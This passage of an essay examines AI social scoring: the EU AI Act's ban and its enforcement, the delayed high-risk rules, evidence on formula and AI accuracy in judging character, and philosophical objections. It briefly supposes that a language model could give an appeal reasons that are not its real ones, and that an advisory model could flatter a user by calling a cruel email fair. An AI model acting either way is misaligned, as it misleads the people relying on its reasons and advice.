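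However, the platform uses shopping records to decide on a shopping benefit, whereas the city uses volunteering records to set bus fares. The article's rule on unrelated contexts has no exception for small disadvantages, so on a strict reading even a €10 discount could be unlawful. A court might well find this absurd. The city could reduce the risk by paying volunteers' fares to the places where they help, which would connect the benefit to the activity.

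Bologna raised the same question in 2022, when it announced a "smart citizen wallet". Residents who joined would earn points for acts such as recycling and using public transport, and could exchange the points for discounts. Italy's data protection authority opened an inquiry into the plan that year, well before the AI Act applied. Supporters could fairly say that the wallet was voluntary and took nothing from anyone, unlike the points systems in Rongcheng or Meritown.

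Voluntary participation would not be a defence under the AI Act, because the ban has no exception for people who consent. Bologna would have a better defence if the app only added up fixed points for listed acts, since software that does this is unlikely to count as AI. The size and type of reward would matter too. A bus discount for people who take the bus would be easy to defend, but priority for a council flat would be much harder to defend, because an applicant who didn't join could miss out on a home.

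### The dispute over the ban's reach

Critics of the ban think it was aimed at a Chinese system that does not exist. The drafting history partly supports them. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, covered only public authorities that rated people's "trustworthiness". Genicot quotes Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, as saying in 2023 that China used social scoring to control individuals and that Europe would ban it. China has no such national score, and some of its city schemes might not count as AI systems under the Act.

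These critics also doubt that the ban will change much in Europe. According to a recital, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, the ban does not affect lawful evaluations "carried out for a specific purpose". Banks, insurers and welfare agencies can all name one. The Commission adds that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines. The recital is also circular, because it allows lawful scoring without explaining which scoring is lawful.

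Genicot argues that the open wording makes the ban more useful than it looks. Lawmakers extended it to private companies and dropped the word "trustworthiness", so it also covers scores that don't claim to measure morality. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions make an exception for decisions that national law authorises, but the ban has no exceptions. The AI Act could therefore prohibit the score behind an automated welfare decision that the GDPR allows.

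The guidelines support Genicot's position on welfare. Several of their examples resemble real European systems, including the profiling that drove Dutch families into debt over childcare benefits and a Polish system for scoring unemployed people, which Poland dropped after it was found unconstitutional. This support is not fully independent, because Genicot sent a draft of his article to the Commission's team, which copied some of the draft's statements into the guidelines. CAIDP Europe, a group that campaigns on AI policy, cited similar Dutch and French welfare systems when it urged the Dutch data protection authority to keep the ban free of loopholes.

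Some of these systems were already unlawful under older laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a Dutch tax office database of possible fraudsters. The Dutch data protection authority found it unlawful because the office had no legal basis for processing the data and had not defined its purpose clearly enough. The ban adds a legal risk for welfare agencies that use data from unrelated parts of people's lives. It will probably change ordinary credit scoring less, because a bank that uses only financial data can cite detailed rules that permit it.

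### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million. Each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public authorities, so a city could run an unlawful scheme without risking a fine if its country exempts them. EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million.

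National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. The penalty rules took effect on 2 August 2025. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the authorities' enforcement powers take effect later, on 2 August 2026, and in practice enforcement can begin only once a member state has set up its authority.

The Future of Privacy Forum reported that no regulator had announced any action over social scoring, and no case appears to have become public by early December 2026. The lack of cases could mean that companies are obeying the ban, that it covers few systems or that the authorities have barely started work. People who do not know they have been scored are also unlikely to complain.

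The European Commission writes that the ban has direct effect, which means that people can rely on it in a national court without waiting for a regulator, and can ask for an order to stop the scoring while the case continues. This may be the best option for someone scored by a city that regulators can't fine.

### The delay for high-risk systems

AI scoring that the ban doesn't cover will often count as "high-risk" under the Act. Genicot lists several high-risk uses that can involve scoring, including hiring, assessing workers' performance, credit, life and health insurance, and welfare benefits. The Act allows high-risk systems, but the company that supplies one must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make sure that a human can oversee it. The company must also confirm that the system meets these requirements before putting it on the market.

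These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards.

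The employer in the earlier example therefore has 16 more months before the Act's high-risk requirements apply. Until December 2027, a supplier can sell software that scores staff for honesty without meeting the requirements on data quality or human oversight, though the GDPR and discrimination law still apply. The social scoring ban matters more during this delay, even though it was written for extreme cases.

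The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and did not relax the existing bans. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and carry the same maximum fine as the ban on social scoring.

### UNESCO and other countries

In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. It is broader than the European ban, which applies only when scoring leads to unfair treatment, but it is not binding. China adopted it, presumably because its government does not regard its own system as social scoring.

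Texas has a binding ban, worded much like the EU's, that took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies only to government bodies, so it would not stop the landlord who reads applicants' posts. South Korea's AI law, in force since the same month, places duties on companies whose AI is used for high-impact decisions such as hiring and loans. It has no list of banned practices, and is closer to the EU's rules for high-risk systems than to the EU's ban.

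## What an AI should have to show before it judges character

The bans on social scoring leave many uses lawful, so employers, landlords and public bodies still have to decide whether to trust an AI's judgement of someone's character. The usual argument for doing so has three premises:

1. People already judge one another's character and act on what they conclude.
2. They do it badly.
3. A capable AI would do it better.

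The argument's conclusion is that the AI should do the judging. The first premise is true and the second is partly true, but the evidence for the third comes mostly from forecasts that someone could check, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. Several objections would apply even if the AI were always right.

### How badly people judge

The faults of human judges can support using AI only where someone has to judge character anyway, as a family does when it chooses a babysitter. A city doesn't need an opinion on how good each of its residents is. If it buys software to produce one, those faults don't justify the purchase, because no human was making that judgement before.

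The evidence that people judge badly is strongest for detecting lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews which found that people, including professionals, often do no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones.

People judge character better when they know what someone has done. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reports an experiment in which participants judged someone who either shared their preferences or didn't. They showed a bias, rating the person with similar preferences as slightly more moral (4.08, compared with 3.80). But the person's behavior made a difference more than seven times as large, with ratings of 4.86 for someone who had behaved morally and 2.77 for someone who had behaved immorally.

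### When formulas beat experts

The best support for the third premise is older than modern AI. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists:

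| | Burgess's points | First psychiatrist | Second psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about men expected to keep to their parole | 86% | 85% | 80% |
| Correct about men expected to violate it | 51% | 30% | 51% |

The points did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both measures. They also produced an answer for every prisoner, whereas the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

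The psychologist Paul Meehl collected this and similar studies in 1954, and later reviews support his findings, according to Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025). In a review of 136 predictions, formulas were clearly more accurate than experts in 46% of cases, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in less than 6%.

Recht gives a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that a share *q* of people with the same record reoffend, and that a forecaster gives each of them a probability *p* of doing so. A common way to mark forecasts is to square the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting a new offence as 1 and no offence as 0. The forecaster's average penalty is then

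*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The average penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If a fifth of people with that record reoffend, forecasting 20% gives an average penalty of 0.16, and forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Someone who has only the record therefore can't do better than report the rate for similar people, and a formula can do that without being affected by fatigue or personal dislike. An expert could still do better by noticing something outside the record. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema nearly every Friday but has just broken his leg. The reviews suggest that experts miss too many of these exceptions or see exceptions that aren't there.

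But the formula requires a known rate, so someone must have counted how many earlier people with the same record reoffended. Recht stresses that Meehl's result covers only questions with a few possible answers, and only when success means being right on average. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but no later event settles whether the borrower is honest.

### How well AI detects lies

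Lies are easier to study than honesty because a statement can be true or false even when nobody agrees on who is honest. Loconte, Festor and colleagues combined the results of 3,653 models from 25 years of research. When half of the statements were lies, the models were right 74.4% of the time on average. That is much better than most people do unaided, but close to the roughly 70% that people reach when scoring statements by hand using established criteria.

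Language models did no better than older statistical methods. The review included GPT-4.5 and Llama 2, which are well behind today's best models, so newer ones might do better. But several very different methods have typically reached 70–75% accuracy, and the review attributes this more to weak research data than to weak models. Only about an eighth of the reports used statements that researchers could fully verify. Models also did nearly five percentage points worse on a new dataset than on the data used to develop them.

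Real life is even harder because most statements are true. When nine in ten statements in a dataset had the same label, the models' accuracy averaged 83.6%, below the 90% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

Models are not obviously better than acquaintances at judging personality. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites studies in which GPT models inferred people's traits from their writing. The inferred traits correlated at about 0.25 to 0.40 with people's own ratings, and the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* gives correlations of 0.30 to 0.55 for most traits when other people do the rating.

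Even if an AI did judge better, the conclusion would need a fourth premise, that the more accurate judge should do the judging. If an AI spotted dishonest applicants slightly more often than a shop's manager did, the shop might still be better off counting the till every night, which requires no judgment of anyone's character.

### Motives

A man who visits his aunt every Sunday out of love leaves the same record as one who visits for the inheritance. *EudAImonia* explains that for Aristotle a single virtuous act is not enough for a virtuous character, which develops only through repeated activity. But a longer record of visits wouldn't help distinguish the two men, because even ten years of visits would look the same.

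Human judges can't see motives either, so they infer them from unguarded remarks. If a man visits his aunt every week, an AI with access to his messages might judge his motives better than a person could, for example if he kept asking his brother about her will. But reading his messages is far more intrusive, and people who knew that a model was reading theirs would stop writing such things. Motives also often don't matter. The aunt's doctor may only need to know that someone visits every week, in which case the doctor should get a note of the visits without a rating of how loving the nephew is.

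### Value capture

A relative of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen once planned a European holiday with two friends who wore step-counting Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen (2024) uses the story in *Value Capture* to introduce a wider problem. Someone starts with values that are rich or still forming, and an institution offers a simplified version of them, often a number. Value capture happens when that version, exactly as given, comes to dominate the person's decisions.

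People may not notice that a score has changed what they value, because they can still describe their values in the same words. An employee might sincerely say that she wants to be a good colleague, yet judge how well she did each week by the kindness score software assigned to her messages. She would have less reason to sit with a colleague who had received bad news, because the software would not record it.

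Nguyen distinguishes value capture from responding to incentives. When a magazine began ranking American law schools, many schools dropped their distinctive missions because donors and applicants followed the rankings. The administrators' values may not have changed, but many applicants stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and aimed for the highest-ranked school. Capture can also occur without any reward. Governments competed to rise in the United Nations' Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, although no concrete benefit depended on their position.

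The best reply comes from Nguyen's own paper. Using a number as a tool is not capture if the user regularly checks whether it still serves the original purpose. Someone could count steps for a few months, ask whether she felt healthier, and stop if she didn't. Capture isn't always bad, either. Some people buy a Fitbit because they want the extra push. But this reply is much weaker for a score that someone else imposes. Unlike a walker who can take off her Fitbit, an employee whose promotion depends on a kindness score can't ignore it when it conflicts with her own idea of kindness.

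Nguyen mainly argues that values serve people best when people can adapt them to their own lives. Nguyen was miserable rock climbing when the aim was to do harder climbs, but enjoyed it once the aim was to do elegant ones. This argument fits kindness better than theft, because a good friend adapts to what each friend needs, while nobody should adapt the rule against stealing to suit themselves.

### Domination

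In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) imagines an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets her say anything. In Pettit's view she still isn't free, because she speaks only with the employer's permission. He calls this domination, by which he means being subject to someone's power to interfere in one's choices at will, even if that person never uses it. People are secure enough against domination when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

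Suppose a manager receives an accurate honesty score for each of his staff and may use the scores however he likes. Even if he has never punished anyone, his staff have a reason to flatter him.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, reply that automation can reduce domination by government officials. A police officer who decides whose behaviour looks suspicious enough for a search has power over everyone in the street. Software has no will or moods, and if its rules are public, people can know in advance how it will treat them. They accept that this works only if citizens control the system through their representatives and can contest its decisions, and if it considers only factors that everyone can accept. A bank's private lending algorithm would probably not meet these conditions, because it would only carry out the bankers' wishes.

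This argument is good for a speed camera but poor for a language model that forms an overall impression of an employee's emails, because she can't tell beforehand what will lower her score, and her employer can change the standard overnight by rewriting the prompt.

Public control may not solve the problem. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to resist their government are also strong enough to dominate any individual. Pettit answers that citizens can act as a body only through fixed procedures, such as elections, so they can't simply decide to turn on someone.

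Those procedures could still produce a rule that targets an unpopular group, so Pettit adds another test. Someone who loses out, for example because the government builds a prison near her home, should have good reason to think it was just bad luck and would have happened without any official's ill will. Rongcheng's ten-point deduction for complaining "in spite" is hard to reconcile with this test.

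### Room to change

EUI's *The Chinese Social Credit System* observes that a permanent record makes an offence part of someone's history as a good or bad citizen, and that social credit extends such records to many everyday acts. Such a record could be correct and still be unfair to a woman who stole from a shop at 17 and has been honest for the 20 years since. People also learn from their mistakes, and a teenager has little chance to do that if he knows every unkind remark will follow him for life.

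A bad score can help cause the conduct it predicts. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a court that sets a higher bail because it expects someone to reoffend, which can make reoffending more likely. Employers who refuse a former thief every honest job could have a similar effect.

The argument for keeping old records is that other people need protection. Parents would want to know if a babysitter had ever assaulted a child, and most people would agree that they should know. This justifies keeping records of a few serious harms for work where those harms could happen again, but not a lifelong record of rudeness. Forgiveness also takes more than deleting a record, because a friend who forgives knows what happened and decides not to hold it against the person. Deleting a database entry gives someone a fresh start with strangers but doesn't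 repair anything with the people they hurt.

### Disagreement about what is good

Suppose an employee tells her manager that a friend on the team has been leaving early. Some people would call her honest and others disloyal, and both could give good reasons. For such cases, *Position* (2026) distinguishes an AI's task of reflecting the values people hold from that of applying moral principles correctly. Existing tests mostly measure how well an AI reflects people's values. An AI that reflects majority opinion would give low scores to people who disagree with the majority for good reasons. If the AI applies principles instead, someone has to choose them.

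Different models may apply different moral standards. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) gave nine families of models the same questionnaire and scored their answers on five virtues. On courage, the averages ranged from about 72 out of 100 for DeepSeek to 83 for Claude. These scores don't measure how the models would judge people, but they suggest that a company that switches AI suppliers could also change the moral standard it applies.

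People may disagree about morality less than they think, however. In *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon (2022) found that people overestimate how unusual their moral views are. They resist moral scoring by AI because they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them. Some of this resistance therefore rests on a mistake. A scorer could avoid much of the remaining disagreement by considering only acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as stealing from colleagues.

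Agreement on how people score for each act or quality would not settle how much each should count. Suppose everyone agrees that Ana deserves 9 out of 10 for honesty and 5 for kindness, and that Ben deserves 6 and 8. If honesty counts for 60% of the total and kindness for 40%, Ana wins by 7.4 to 6.8. If those weights are reversed, Ben wins by 7.2 to 6.6. Human managers impose their own weights too, but those weights vary between managers, while copies of a single model all impose the same ones.

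### Evidence a scorer should provide

Wang and colleagues would treat any system that makes decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their futures as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven common flaws. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the developer, who has data that the people being scored lack.

The developer should first show that the score predicts what it is meant to predict. An American system called ImpactPro was supposed to identify patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted their healthcare costs, which also depend on how easily people can get treatment. A shop that wanted to test an honesty score could score all its new staff, hide the results from managers so they don't watch low scorers more closely, and compare the scores with verified thefts a year later.

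Such a test needs a lot of people. If 2% of staff steal, 500 new employees would include only ten thieves. If the score flagged seven of them, the share of thieves it would catch in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The shop also couldn't count thieves it never caught.

Error rates for each group would show whether the score's mistakes fall mainly on certain people, such as those who write in a particular dialect. But if a shop has records of only ten thieves and divides them among five groups, it has an average of two in each and can conclude almost nothing. The records used to check the score may also be biased. If security guards watch young men most closely, they will catch more young men, and a score that unfairly singles out young men will look accurate.

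An AI's judgments should also stay stable when developers replace the model, which they do often. An employer should rescore a fixed set of old cases whenever the model changes and compare individual results as well as averages. Both versions could pass 700 of 1,000 applicants, yet the new one could reject 60 people whom the old one accepted. The employer could keep using the old model, but Recht warns that prediction rules become less accurate as the population changes.

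To test resistance to manipulation, a developer could pay people to raise their scores without changing how they behave, as researchers did with phone habits in Kenya. A developer can spot some bad incentives before running such a test. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how many years of life a transplant was likely to add. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get one, so the rule would have given people with kidney disease a reason not to look after themselves. A system that passed the test also wouldn't stay resistant, because people would share new tricks once jobs depended on the score.

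### Limits on how others can use the score

Good results for one purpose are weak evidence that a system will work for another. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes earlier research in which lie detection was nearly 80% accurate for statements from real trials but only slightly better than chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends. A developer should therefore name one decision the score is meant for, and customers should be legally bound not to use the score for anything else.

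Such a limit could fail without anyone breaking it on purpose. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical welfare system in which AI agents work for both citizens and public authorities. The agents learn from past dealings which others to cooperate with and which to exclude, and together they produce a kind of social scoring that nobody designed. The thought experiment suggests that regulators should check what happens to people as well as each system's official purpose.

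Limiting the stakes makes every error less harmful and gives people less reason to cheat. For example, a low score might lead to a conversation but never to dismissal. This protection would disappear if the manager treated the conversation as a formality. The court in Amsterdam, for instance, found that Uber had not shown that its human reviews were more than symbolic. Small penalties can also add up if many organisations use the same score.

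Records that expire give people room to change. A scorer could delete the record of an act after a fixed time or gradually reduce its weight. If the weight halves every year, a 100-point deduction counts for 50 points after one year and about 12 after three, so recent conduct matters most and nobody has to wait for a set date before their score improves. But deleting a record may not remove copies that other companies hold, or undo what a model has already learned from it. An employer might also become suspicious of a gap in someone's record.

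### Ways to challenge or refuse a score

Giving people reasons and a way to appeal lets them correct mistakes that only they know about. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials often relied on incorrect data, and the parents had no way to challenge it. Wang and colleagues put the number of parents wrongly accused of fraud at 30,000. An appeal does little good if the stated reasons are not the real ones, and a language model can easily give reasons that are not. Appeals also take a lot of staff time. If 10,000 people receive a score, a tenth of them appeal and each appeal takes two hours, the reviewers need 2,000 hours, or more than a year's work for one person. A company that bought the software to save staff time would be tempted to make appeals difficult.

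An independent audit guards against developers who exaggerate. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It claimed the tool scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers later measured 0.63, after hundreds of hospitals had used the tool. Auditors need access to the model, the data and the outcomes, and the company shouldn't be able to choose a friendly auditor. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate at all. These questions are most useful before anyone builds the system, because by the time a finished product is audited, the company has already spent its money.

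Several judges can correct one another only if they make different mistakes, and language models share some prejudices. Adding a person may not help either. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, some partly false, with verdicts from a supposed AI whose accuracy they had set at either 54% or 89%. People followed the more accurate version more closely, but they departed more from a verdict the more confident it was, especially if it accused someone of lying. Their changes either made the results worse or had no effect. Reluctance to call someone a liar protects some honest people, though, so a person might still be a useful check when a false accusation would do much more harm than a missed lie.

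A right to refuse would answer several objections, since people who can refuse are harder to dominate. But an employer may draw conclusions from a refusal. Suppose applicants have scores from 1 to 10, in equal numbers, and may keep them private. If the employer assumes that anyone who does so has the average score of 5.5, everyone with 6 or more will reveal theirs. The rest now average 3, so applicants with 4 or 5 reveal theirs too. This continues until only those with a score of 1 have nothing to gain by revealing it, so the employer can infer that anyone who keeps their score private has a 1. To make refusal a real option, the law would have to stop employers from accepting scores, even from applicants who offer them, and ensure that people without a score get an equally good assessment.

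### Advice and verdicts

An AI could also assess someone's conduct for that person alone. Liu, Moore and colleagues discuss philosophers' proposals for an "artificial moral advisor", which would help people make moral decisions. A man might ask one whether his email to his sister was unfair. He knows what happened between them, so he can correct the AI's mistakes or ignore its answer, and he gains nothing by tricking it. If the same AI sent its assessment to his employer, he could no longer correct or ignore it, and he would have a reason to trick the AI.

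Most of the objections are therefore weaker for advice, but the one about value capture is not. Someone could come to care more about the AI's approval than about his sister. *Position* also cites evidence that people see AI systems as comparable to expert ethicists in moral expertise, so they may trust the advice too much. A model that flatters its user could tell him that a cruel email was fair.

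What people tell an AI adviser can also be used to judge them later. If the company that runs the adviser keeps the conversations, a future employer, insurer or court may ask for them. People would then stop confessing what they most need advice about. An adviser should store as little as possible and let the user delete all of it.

### Uses that some authors would forbid

UNESCO's recommendation rejects social scoring altogether. A single score for how good someone is, the most ambitious form of moral scoring, would also fail the first test above, because no outcome shows how good a person is.

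*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that where someone's life or liberty is at stake, a machine's decision can be unjust even if it is correct and human experts agree with it. Respect for human dignity requires a moral agent who can be held responsible for the decision. On this view, no improvement in accuracy would allow an AI to sentence a defendant or refuse a prisoner parole.

A prisoner might prefer the machine's judgment if it would have released him when a prejudiced parole board would not. Burgess hoped his point system would lead to more liberal parole. One possible compromise is to let an AI recommend release but never detention, and to make a human judge responsible for every decision to keep someone in prison. The judge would have to hear the prisoner and would be free to disagree with the forecast.
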